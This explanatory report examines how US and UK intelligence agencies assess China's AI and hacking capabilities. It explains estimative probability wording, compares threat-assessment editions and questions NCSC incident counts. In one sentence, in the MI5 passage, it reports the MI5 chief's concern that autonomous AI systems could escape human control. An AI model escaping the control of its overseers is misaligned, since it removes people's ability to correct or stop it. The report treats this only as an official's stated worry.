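# China's AI and cyber capabilities in US and UK threat assessments, and the "AI arms race" claim

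## How US and UK security assessments are made and how to read them

US and UK intelligence and security agencies regularly publish assessments of China's artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities and how its hackers operate. American agencies call China their country's most capable AI competitor, and agencies in both countries consider it one of the most serious hacking threats they face. Many officials also say that Chinese firms copy American AI, and that the US and China are in an "arms race" whose winner will hold lasting economic and military power. Some researchers and the Chinese government dispute parts of that account.

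Both sides of the argument cite government documents, some of which carry much more weight than others. The most important are threat assessments, in which intelligence or security agencies publish their judgements about who could do harm, how, and how likely it is. Politicians often repeat an agency's conclusion but leave out its doubts, so it helps to know who first made a claim and what rules they followed.

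### Who speaks

In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the CIA, and publishes their common view. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps defend military and government networks. The FBI investigates hacking and espionage inside the country and gathers evidence that prosecutors can use in court. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian body, helps federal departments and private operators, such as power and telephone companies, protect their systems. The Pentagon reports to Congress each year on China's armed forces and has its own hackers in the Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF).

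GCHQ is roughly Britain's equivalent of the NSA. Its public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises companies and public bodies on cyber defence and helps them after attacks. MI5 counters spying and terrorism at home. MI6 runs human sources abroad and publishes very little, so the public mostly learns its views from occasional speeches by its chief.

Britain also has a body whose main job is to assess what the agencies collect, the Joint Intelligence Organisation. It writes assessments for the prime minister and senior policymakers, using secret reports, news media, academic work and any other available sources. Senior officials from across government then review and endorse them in the Joint Intelligence Committee. Few of these assessments are published. The fullest public British judgements come from the NCSC's own assessment team. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence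 and cyber intrusion* explains that the team combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources.

### Four kinds of document

A coordinated assessment carries the most weight on broad questions, because several agencies had to agree on it. The main American example is ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which Congress requires. ODNI's National Intelligence Council prepared it with every part of the intelligence community, using information available up to 14 March 2026. One of its judgements is that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. The public version omits the secret sources, so readers get the conclusion without most of the evidence.

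The public version also contains some politics. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, forbids analysts to shape an assessment for any agenda or policy. Yet ODNI's 2026 foreword credits President Trump with success at the Mexican border. This is a reason to read the foreword differently from the technical judgements that follow, but not to discard those judgements.

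The technical advisory is narrower and usually easier to test. Agencies write it for network defenders, to describe how a particular group breaks in and what traces it leaves. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, NSA and CNMF, 2026) traces a hacking group to a named company in Nanjing and lists the group's operations by date, including failures. In May 2018 the group scanned the US Department of Energy for weaknesses but did not get in, and in May 2024 it took data from more than 300 organisations around the world. An advisory like this is good evidence about the operations it describes, but much weaker evidence about China's overall strategy, which advisories are seldom written to assess.

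A speech by an agency head mixes assessed judgements with calls to action. On 3 November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, launched the agency's annual review. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), the text of his speech stated that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure and was best placed to do so. "Highly likely" is a defined term, explained below, but "best placed" is not. Horne was also urging British organisations to spend more on security, which is part of his job and gave him a reason to use vivid language.

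The headlines that day were stronger than the NCSC's judgement. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had assessed it as highly likely that, by 2028, a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and criminals are its main users. The agency's own press release, *Cyber chief*, described the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks within two years, and the newspaper wrote that the UK "must expect" one. Both headlines left out the probability. A hurried reader could also connect the forecast to the remark about China, although the forecast was about a type of attack and named no country.

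Statements by politicians and ministries rank last as evidence. In July 2025 the White House published its AI policy plan under the title "Winning the Race". The title shows how the administration wanted to frame its policy, but it isn't evidence that a race exists. The Straits Times noted that China, like Russia and Iran, has repeatedly rejected accusations of hostile hacking. China's denials likewise show the government's position but don't settle what its hackers did.

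### What the probability words mean

Agencies state how sure they are in estimative language, a fixed set of probability words. The analyst Sherman Kent illustrated the idea in the 1960s in a CIA essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, by imagining a briefer describing a foreign airfield. The briefer said "almost certainly" about the airfield's purpose to show the judgment was a "90-percenter, not a 100", and could use "probably" for a less certain guess about whether the runways would be extended.

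The American rules became stricter after the failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which preceded the 2003 invasion. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that made the handling of uncertainty one of the tests of an intelligence product, and a 2007 directive turned the law into working rules. The present directive dates from 2015 and has since been amended. According to the UK government, Britain's probability scale began in Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, in the early 2000s, and the whole assessment community now uses an updated form. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current ranges.

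| US term (alternative) | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance (remote) | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely (highly improbable) | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely (improbable) | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance (roughly even odds) | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
| Likely (probable) | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
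| Very likely (highly probable) | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain (nearly certain) | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

The US and UK scales nearly match at the top but differ in the middle. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK one, which sounds much more alarming. Kent's 90% case would no longer count as "almost certain" on either scale.

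"Likely" is a weaker word than it sounds. If American analysts use the scale well, between 20 and 45 of every hundred judgements they call likely will turn out false, compared with between one and five of every hundred they call almost certain. The difference grows when an argument needs several judgements to hold at once. Two independent "likely" judgements are both true between 30% and 64% of the time, and two "almost certain" ones at least 90% of the time. An argument that moves from China's capabilities to its intentions and then to the consequences relies on several judgements in this way, although they are rarely independent.

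Terms at the low end of the scale need the same care. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC judged AI "unlikely" to change the basic goals of hostile actors and "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. On the British yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of about 25–35%, which is higher than most readers would assume from the word.

A confidence rating describes how well supported an estimate is, which is separate from how probable the event is. British analysts rate confidence high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or fast-changing the subject is. Suppose an analyst estimates a 70% chance that a foreign state has hidden access to a power company's network. If the estimate rests on one untested informant, confidence may be low, and a single new report could overturn it. Months of network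 records would support the same 70% with higher confidence, and a new report would change it less. ODNI bars its analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Analysts may not always follow these standards faithfully. The NCSC states that its assessment team uses the yardstick for every judgement and prediction it makes. US practice seems looser. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework; analysts use "likely" and "unlikely" without the percentages in mind. The US ranges are probably best taken as a rough guide.

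Many important sentences, including ODNI's ranking of China as the most capable AI competitor, contain no probability word. Analysts may have left it out because they regard the point as established fact, or they may have dropped it for a public audience. An outsider usually cannot tell which, so a missing probability word should not be read as 100%. "Could", "may" and "has the ability to" are weaker still, because they describe only what is possible and fit almost any probability. British guidance warns analysts against phrases such as "might happen" for this reason.

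### What outsiders can check

Claims about how well Chinese AI models perform are among the easier ones to test. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers without government access can run one on any model available to them. The scores are flawed, since a developer may have trained its model on the test questions, but other researchers can find and debate those flaws publicly.

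Court records are the next best source. They contain names, dates and sometimes messages or payment records. But an indictment gives only the prosecutors' side, and defendants in China rarely appear in American courts, so in many hacking cases no defence lawyer tests the evidence.

Advisories often include indicators of compromise (IOCs), which are traces such as internet addresses, domain names and malicious files. The FBI and its partners published two downloadable lists of them for the QTFY group, and any network operator can search its own records for a match. A match shows that a machine had contact with the hackers' equipment, but not who gave the orders. Indicators also go out of date quickly, because hackers linked to China now route their traffic through large networks of hijacked home routers and similar devices. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned of "IOC extinction",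 in which indicators disappear as fast as defenders find them.

Attribution, the finding that a particular state, company or group carried out an operation, is harder to verify. The FBI, NSA and CNMF wrote that the Nanjing company had business relationships with units of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. They described their sources for the advisory as a whole only as "incident response and investigative techniques". Readers can check some supporting details, such as bids by the company's partners for work at a Chinese military university, but they mostly have to take the link to the ministry's units on trust. They can also find small errors, such as the same Chinese company name printed beside three different organisations.

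Agreement among governments makes an assessment somewhat more credible. NCSC (2025) lists thirteen countries as signatories to an August 2025 advisory on a campaign that overlaps with the group known as Salt Typhoon. CISA (2025) describes the advisory as based on investigations in several countries, which is stronger support than a single agency's claim. But allies share intelligence, so the thirteen signatures may represent far fewer than thirteen independent findings.

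Intentions are the hardest thing to assess. Outsiders cannot see a foreign leader's plans, and often the agencies cannot either. In Kent's airfield example, the foreign government might not yet have decided whether to lengthen the runways, and then there would have been no secret to steal. PHIA, the office that sets British analytical standards, therefore asks analysts to separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. Short public summaries often do not show that distinction.

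### Three AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may no longer be one.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run the model. Outsiders can test and modify it freely, and the developer cannot take it back. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access over the internet.

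Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Only a few regions can make the most advanced chips, so governments can restrict their supply. Developers short of compute can reduce how much they need in several ways, including distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Chronology, 2017 to December 2026

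- **July 2017:** China's State Council publishes a national AI plan that aims for world leadership by 2030.
- **October 2022:** The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.
- **February 2024:** US agencies and allies warn that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, have gained hidden access to American infrastructure for use in a crisis.
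- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that rivals leading American systems on several benchmarks.
- **27 August 2025:** Thirteen countries issue the Salt Typhoon advisory, and the NSA names three Chinese companies as suppliers to China's intelligence services and military.
- **18 March 2026:** ODNI releases its annual threat assessment, as Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, records.
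- **23 April 2026:** The NSA (2026), the NCSC and other agencies publish joint guidance on China-linked networks of hijacked devices.
- **26 August 2026:** The FBI, NSA and CNMF publish their advisory on the QTFY group.
- **3 November 2026:** The NCSC publishes its annual review, with forecasts of AI-enabled attacks to 2028.

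## What US agencies say about Chinese AI and hacking

The main public statement of the US position is the annual threat assessment that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released in March 2026. In it, the intelligence agencies jointly call China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI and "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to US government, private-sector and critical infrastructure networks. They add that China aims to replace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030.

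The cyber ranking is based on what Chinese hackers have already done and keep doing, while the AI ranking compares countries' capabilities and puts China second, behind the United States.

### The position at its strongest

ODNI considers the United States the leader in AI innovation, including advanced chip design, and thinks this lead is driving other powers to build their own AI industries. It thinks China has the best chance of catching up because of its large talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding and growing number of foreign partnerships. According to the assessment, China is using these to drive AI adoption "at scale" at home and abroad.

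A country with slightly worse AI models could still gain a great deal if its factories, hospitals and armed forces adopted them sooner. The agencies do not say this explicitly, but it is probably the most persuasive reading of their list, because partnerships and state funding help to spread AI at least as much as they help to invent it.

ODNI says leadership in AI matters because it gives the United States a "first-mover advantage". An early leader can, for example, set technical standards that later entrants have to follow. ODNI therefore sees other powers' "robust progress" as a challenge to American competitiveness and national security. The agencies did not estimate how large the advantage is or how long it would last. They were more emphatic about quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption, writing that early developers would gain an "extraordinary technological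 advantage".

The assessment also says that armed forces have used AI in recent conflicts to help choose targets and speed up decisions, and that it could help to design weapons, support hacking and defence against hacking, and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. These remarks are about AI in general and are not findings about the Chinese military.

The agencies judge that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups will "almost certainly" continue their hacking operations, because the intelligence and money are so valuable to them. They also say China and Russia are continuing to pre-position, meaning they gain hidden access to infrastructure in peacetime so that they could disrupt it in a crisis. The agencies add that China has shown it can compromise American infrastructure both to spy and to gain an advantage in a future conflict.

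The document's most concrete forecast is that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyber attacks would "probably" cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport. "Recoverable" suggests delays to trains, ports and flights, and perhaps to troops, but no lasting collapse.

Together, these judgements describe a rival that is closest to the United States in AI, has set a date for overtaking it, and has already broken into the systems it would want to disrupt in a war. The judgements are serious, but ODNI keeps those on AI separate from those on cyber. The agencies do not write anywhere in the 2026 assessment that China uses AI for hacking, so anyone who combines the two rankings into a single threat needs other evidence for the link.

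As Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March 2026 and said she was conveying the agencies' views, not her own. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, repeated the AI ranking but left out the 2030 aim. She also named China and Russia together as the most persistent and active cyber threats, whereas the written version describes only China that way and calls Russia a "persistent, advanced" threat. The speech was short, so this is probably not a change of judgement.

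She went further than the document on one point, testifying that AI innovation "will likely accelerate" threats in cyberspace. She cited an August 2025 operation in which hackers used an AI tool to steal data from governments, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions and extort them. She did not attribute the operation to China or any other state.

### How the wording changed from 2024 to 2026

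The table compares the main passages on China, AI and hacking in the last three editions.

| Subject | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's aim in AI | AI is one of five priority fields in a drive to become a science and technology superpower | China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the US as the most influential AI power by 2030 | China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" |
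| China's strengths in AI | A state-owned enterprise's plan to put at least $13.7 billion into AI and other emerging industries | A boom in Chinese generative models; world-leading firms in voice and image recognition and surveillance | "Most capable competitor"; talent, data, state funding, partnerships and adoption at scale |
| Chinese state use of AI | Experiments with generative AI in influence operations | The military "probably plans" to use language models for deception and to support attacks | No specific Chinese military or intelligence use |
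| Chips | Progress on 7-nanometre chips, with trouble producing the most advanced ones in volume | Much the same, with more technical detail | China is speeding up efforts to depend less on the US |
| Theft of technology | Theft and hacking listed among China's methods | Hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property stolen from companies on three continents | Not mentioned |
| Cyber ranking | Most active and persistent threat | Most active and persistent threat | Most active and persistent threat |
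| Cases of hacking | Intrusions affecting infrastructure in Guam | Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, by name | None named |
| Cyber attacks in a crisis | Possible strikes to slow US decisions, cause panic and hinder deployments | Much the same | "Probably" significant but recoverable disruption to transport, if the US intervenes over Taiwan |

The cyber ranking has barely changed, but AI has become much more prominent. In 2024 AI was listed with energy, biotechnology, quantum science and semiconductors. By 2026 it had its own section, which ranked China directly against the United States.

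In 2025 the agencies said China "almost certainly" had a strategy for 2030, and in 2026 they stated the aim without any probability word. The change probably matters little, because the Chinese government set the goal publicly in 2017. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026), an article on competition among Chinese AI companies, says the goal comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject. The 2026 assessment does not estimate how likely China is to reach the goal, which is the harder question.

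The most significant passage dropped from the 2026 edition was about the Chinese military and large language models, the text-generating systems behind modern chatbots. In 2025 the agencies judged that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) probably planned to use these models to deceive opponents, produce fake news, imitate people online and "enable attack networks". The passage connected Chinese AI with Chinese hacking, and nothing has replaced it.

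The agencies also dropped the subject of theft from the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition reported that, as of 2021, as many as 80% of American economic espionage cases involved Chinese entities. That figure was already old and counted only cases that investigators had found, so it was weak evidence of the real amount of theft. The US government returned to the subject of copying in a September 2026 advisory on distillation.

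Two explanations for the shorter text seem plausible, though the public version doesn't show which is right. The administration may have wanted a milder document to help preserve the agreement that President Trump and President Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. ODNI wrote that China is giving priority to a "productive, stable economic relationship" with the United States. But the agencies kept China's cyber ranking and described its hacking capabilities as "formidable", which counts somewhat against this political explanation. The text may instead be shorter because the 2026 edition puts border security, drugs and terrorism first and covers technology by theme, which leaves less room for detail about each country.

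The omission does not mean the government retracted its earlier claim. The FBI and its partners published the QTFY advisory five months after the 2026 assessment, so the government was still paying attention to Chinese hacking.

### What the 2026 assessment leaves out

The assessment includes no measure of the AI gap, such as capability lag (the time one country's models take to match the other's), benchmark scores, chip numbers or spending totals. China could be the "most capable competitor" whether it was three months or three years behind the United States.

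The difference matters for policy. Suppose Congress is considering a safety rule that would delay new American models by three months. The delay would use up the whole American lead if Chinese developers trail by three months, but only about an eighth of it if they trail by two years. A legislator relying only on the public assessment could not tell which case applied.

Leaving out a number is partly defensible because the gap changes quickly and depends on which tasks one measures, and because ODNI offers policymakers more information in classified briefings. But secrecy is a weak excuse, since much of the relevant evidence is public and the agencies could have cited published test results without revealing any source. The 2024 and 2025 editions did at least include some detail on China's ability to make chips.

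The China pages don't name Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, the labels for two groups of intrusions that government and private investigators have described at length. Either name would help readers find the technical advisories and check parts of the claim that China "has shown its ability" to compromise infrastructure. As written, readers have to take the claim on trust, even though there is better evidence for it than for almost anything else in those pages.

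ODNI's foreword also warns readers against thinking that "every problem in the world directly threatens us", and against underrating the threats that do. People who quote the rankings tend to leave this warning out. It fits an administration that wanted to narrow America's commitments abroad, but the analysts show similar restraint later in the assessment. They write that the idea of an "adversary alignment" between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea "overstates the depth of cooperation", and they expect China and the United States to find some common interests. These passages don't weaken the cyber ranking, but they make the assessment poor support for the view that China is an unlimited threat.

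### Where the Pentagon goes further

The Pentagon's annual report on the PLA, released in December 2025, describes China in more alarming terms than ODNI does. It called China's recent military build-up "historic", according to *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025). The report covers one potential opponent's forces, so it concentrates on what those forces could do, while ODNI has to compare China with drug gangs, terrorists and other states.

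The Pentagon named the Volt Typhoon campaign and treated it as a demonstration of capabilities that could disrupt the US military in a conflict. It also judged that Chinese progress on language models during 2024 had narrowed the gap with the leading American models, but did not say by how much. ODNI did not say in its 2026 text whether the gap was narrowing or widening.

The Pentagon wrote that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Three months later, ODNI wrote that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027. Both statements can be true, because the Pentagon was describing an ability and ODNI was describing a plan. If a politician quotes only one of them, the impression it leaves will depend heavily on which one.

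### Where the Commission goes further

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) makes the strongest claims of the three. Congress created it in October 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security and to recommend laws. It is part of the legislative branch, not an intelligence agency, so ODNI's analytic standards do not bind it. *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the Commission as "known for its generally hardline stance" on China. That stance has support in both parties, however, and the opening letter of USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* records "a broad and bipartisan consensus" on the contents.

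The Commission's claims about technological leadership go well beyond ODNI's "first-mover advantage". According to USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor" and benefit economically far into the century. A year later, the Commission wrote that whoever leads in quantum technology (with AI added in brackets) "will control the encryption of the digital economy", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The Commission states both predictions as certainties, whereas an intelligence analyst would normally have to assign a probability.

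The Commission also makes a stronger claim than ODNI about Chinese intentions. In a summary of the 2025 report, the research group Beyond the Horizon writes that Volt Typhoon entered American water, power and transport systems with the "specific intent" of causing panic and paralysing US mobilisation in a conflict. ODNI's 2024 and 2025 editions also mentioned panic, but as the purpose of attacks that Beijing might order if it thought war was close. According to this summary, the Commission attributed that purpose to intrusions that had already happened. The Commission may well be right, since water systems hold little worth spying on, but it is inferring a motive, which is harder to prove than the break-ins.

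The latest edition, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on 18 November 2026. One chapter is about China's "Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights", meaning everything from the silicon in the chips to the parameters of the finished models. Another describes how China turns data into "Assets and Ammunition". ODNI says China wants to lead in AI and depend less on American suppliers. Controlling the whole supply chain is a considerably larger ambition, and the word "ammunition" presents commercial data as a weapon.

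Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, describes several of the report's 30 recommendations, all on AI. The Commission thinks American use of Chinese open-weight models may put data and networks at risk. It proposes independent security tests and time-limited permits before anyone uses these models in critical infrastructure, national security work or the handling of sensitive personal data. It also wants developers to disclose more about their models' origins. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. Data brokers could not pass sensitive personal data to anyone under Chinese jurisdiction, even with the consent of the person concerned.

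ODNI makes no policy recommendations like these, which show what the Commission thinks Congress should do. A reader can accept the risk the Commission describes while doubting the remedy. The concern about open-weight models is also specific. A power company that runs a Chinese model may be taking a security risk whether or not China is winning an AI race.

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff working paper from March, argues that open models take less compute to deploy, so Chinese manufacturers can adopt them widely without the best chips. Each factory that does so produces industrial data that foreign competitors do not have, and that data can improve the next round of products. If this is right, US chip controls could limit the compute China has for training and China could still gain an AI advantage in manufacturing. The paper offers a mechanism for the "adoption at scale" that ODNI's threat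 assessment mentions only briefly and does not explain. Chinese policy may be changing, though. In a bulletin of 10 November 2026, USCC reported that China had proposed rules to restrict exports of its frontier AI models.

The table below lists each main claim with its probability wording and evidence. The narrower forecasts usually include a probability word, but most of the broadest claims don't.

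| Claim | Document | Probability wording | Evidence shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the most capable AI competitor | ODNI, 2026 | None | A list of strengths; no measure of the gap |
| China aims to lead in AI by 2030 | ODNI, 2026 | None ("almost certainly" in 2025) | None cited, but China published the goal in 2017 |
| AI leadership brings a first-mover advantage | ODNI, 2026 | None | None |
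| China is the most active and persistent cyber threat | ODNI, 2026 | None | No named cases; the 2025 edition had two |
| Chinese and other hackers will continue their operations | ODNI, 2026 | "Almost certainly" | Their motives: intelligence and money |
| Chinese cyber attacks would disrupt US transport if the US fought over Taiwan | ODNI, 2026 | "Probably" | None |
| The PLA plans to use language models for deception and to support attacks | ODNI, 2025 | "Probably" | None |
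| AI will accelerate cyber threats | Gabbard, 2026 | "Likely" | One extortion case, with no state named |
| Chinese intrusions show an ability to disrupt the US military | Pentagon, 2025 | "Could" | Volt Typhoon, by name |
| The leader in key technologies will tip the balance of power | USCC, 2024 | "Will", with no estimate | An argument about first-mover advantages |
| Volt Typhoon's purpose is to cause panic and paralyse mobilisation | Commission's 2025 report, as summarised by Beyond the Horizon | None | The types of system the hackers entered |

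## What UK agencies say about Chinese AI and hacking

In its November 2026 annual review, the NCSC called Chinese activity the "most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge" facing the UK. It described Russia as the most audacious cyber threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*.

Skill and persistence matter most to a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years without being noticed, while audacity is closer to a willingness to do damage and risk being caught. One of the NCSC's case studies was an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which the UK and the EU blamed on a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service. If the attack had worked, 500,000 people could have lost power.

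In the review's main forecast about states and AI, the NCSC judged it highly likely that by 2028 "China, Russia, and other nation states" would routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their geopolitical goals. It singled out China only as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and judged it highly likely that China intended to do so.

*China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, left out Russia and described the forecast as a claim about China alone. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that the UK had no evidence and was using hacking as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI. Her complaint about evidence is reasonable when applied to the judgement about intent, because Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave no example or source for it. It is much weaker against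 the claim that Chinese hackers are skilled and persistent, since the NCSC and its allies have published technical details of their operations.

The NCSC's language on China has become more pointed since 2022, when it listed China with Russia and other states as the most acute cyber threats. Its 2023 review called China an "epoch-defining challenge". In October 2025 the NCSC called it a "highly sophisticated and capable threat actor", according to Computer Weekly's *China responsible for rising cyber attacks, says NCSC*, and the agency's director of operations confirmed that China-linked groups were behind a rising number of attacks on the UK. In 2026 it went further and ranked China first for skill. These phrases don't belong to a fixed scale, so the change is weaker evidence than a change in a probability word such as "likely" would be.

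### What the agency heads have said

Officials and journalists often cite two other speeches Richard Horne gave in 2026. At the NCSC's CYBERUK conference in Glasgow on 21 April, he said China's cyber operations showed "an eye-watering level of sophistication", according to Insurance Journal's *UK Says Iran, China Drive Regular Significant Cyberattacks* (2026). According to press reports, he also called China a peer competitor in cyberspace, which would be a stronger claim because it compares China's abilities with those of Britain and its allies. He said Britain was operating "in a space between peace and war", and the government announced £90 million for cyber defence at the same event.

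Horne's second speech was a June lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. He mainly presented figures on attacks against infrastructure, which are discussed below.

GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, spoke more broadly about technology in a lecture in May 2026. She called China "a science and tech superpower" and warned of a "narrowing window" in which to stay ahead. This is the closest a British agency head has come to the American argument about an AI lead. But "narrowing window" could refer to a shrinking advantage in research, intelligence gathering or code-breaking, among other things. The phrase also doesn't indicate how large the advantage is now, and the same omission weakens the American assessment.

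MI5 is more concerned with people than with computer networks. In his annual threat update in October 2025, its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, said that Chinese state actors threaten UK national security "every day". He cited cyber espionage, covert technology transfer, interference in public life and the intimidation of Beijing's critics in Britain. The number of people MI5 was investigating over state threats, including suspected work for Russia, Iran and others, had risen by 35% in a year. McCallum's longer-term worry about AI was that autonomous systems could escape human control, whoever builds them.

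A month later MI5 warned members of Parliament that Chinese intelligence officers were using recruiters on LinkedIn to approach people with access to politics. A recruiter offering paid consultancy work doesn't need advanced AI or malware, and the approach wouldn't appear in the NCSC's incident counts or in any benchmark results.

### What the incident figures count

The NCSC counts the incidents it handles each year. The totals include incidents caused by criminals and by every hostile state, so they can't show how much of the hacking is Chinese.

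The best-known figure is the NCSC's count of "nationally significant" incidents, which rose from 89 to 204 in the year to August 2025, an increase of about 130% according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). To qualify, an attack must seriously affect a large organisation or pose a risk to the government or essential services, according to Insurance Journal. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute, noted in *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) that nearly half of the incidents the NCSC handled were now nationally significant, and called the findings a wake-up call.

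The next year's count fell to 80. The table sets the two years side by side; the last row is a subtraction.

| NCSC count | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| Incidents needing NCSC support | 429 | 337 |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 |
| Other incidents needing support | 225 | 257 |

Reports rose by 6% and less serious incidents rose slightly, but nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. Britain may have had fewer serious incidents by chance, or the NCSC may have become stricter about which incidents it counts as nationally significant.

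The April speech makes the second explanation more plausible. Horne said the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week and that the rate had been fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, the agency would have counted about 130 between the start of September and the day he spoke, well above the 80 it later reported for the full year. Either the two figures count different things or the NCSC reclassified some incidents. Until it explains the difference, the fall is poor evidence that Britain has become safer. The earlier jump from 89 to 204 also calls for some caution.

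Horne also said in April that hostile governments, rather than criminals, were now behind most of the nationally significant incidents. In June he said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem" in the year to May 2026, and that it believed around 75% were linked to states. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports these figures, though its headline presents the NCSC's belief as fact.

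Seventy-five per cent of 200 incidents is about 150. Horne named Russia, China and Iran together as the states increasingly targeting essential services, so China's share could be most of the 150 or a small part of it. The 75 per cent figure may also overstate the share of attacks that come from states, because the NCSC is part of an intelligence agency that tracks foreign governments, and a company that pays off a criminal gang may never report the attack.

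Cost figures also do not separate China's share from the rest. The NCSC cites government research that estimates malicious cyber activity from all sources costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year. Its most prominent example is the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which reported about £196 million in direct costs. A criminal group claimed responsibility for that attack. A politician who quotes the £14.7 billion figure in a speech about China is therefore attributing to Beijing a lot of damage done by others.

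### Engaging and challenging China at once

The UK government wants Chinese trade and investment, and wants to stop Chinese espionage. Labour came to power in 2024 promising to cooperate with China where it could, compete where it needed to and challenge it where it must. Ministers have kept to that approach and say they won't trade security for economic access.

In December 2025 the UK government imposed sanctions on two China-based companies, i-Soon and Integrity Technology Group, which it accused of hacking the UK and its allies. China protested in both capitals, according to Guo and Li (2026) in *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*. In January 2026 ministers approved a large new Chinese embassy near the Tower of London, despite critics' warnings that it could become a base for spying. The heads of MI5 and GCHQ advised that nobody could eliminate every risk from the site, but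 that the planned safeguards were proportionate.

This approach needs careful wording, and a spying case that collapsed in 2025 showed the drawbacks. Prosecutors had charged Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher, with passing information to China between 2021 and 2023. Both men denied it. The charges came under the Official Secrets Act 1911, which made it a crime to collect or pass on information that could be useful to "an enemy".

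The Act doesn't define "enemy". In a separate case about spying for Russia, judges ruled that an enemy could include a country that threatened national security at the time of the offence, even without a war. Prosecutors therefore needed a government witness to say that China had been such a threat at the time of the alleged offences. The deputy national security adviser, Matthew Collins, gave three written statements. He described large-scale Chinese espionage that harmed British interests, but he didn't describe China in general as a threat to national security, as the prosecutors wanted. His last statement repeated the government's line about cooperating with, competing with and challenging China. The Crown Prosecution Service dropped the case in September 2025, weeks before the trial.

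The prime minister, Sir Keir Starmer, argued that the evidence had to reflect the policy of the Conservative government of the time, which had not classed China as an enemy. Critics replied that official documents from those years contained many warnings about China. Great Yorkshire Radio cited two NCSC reviews. The 2022 edition listed China among the regimes posing the most acute cyber threat, and the 2023 edition referred to "advanced threats" from China to critical infrastructure.

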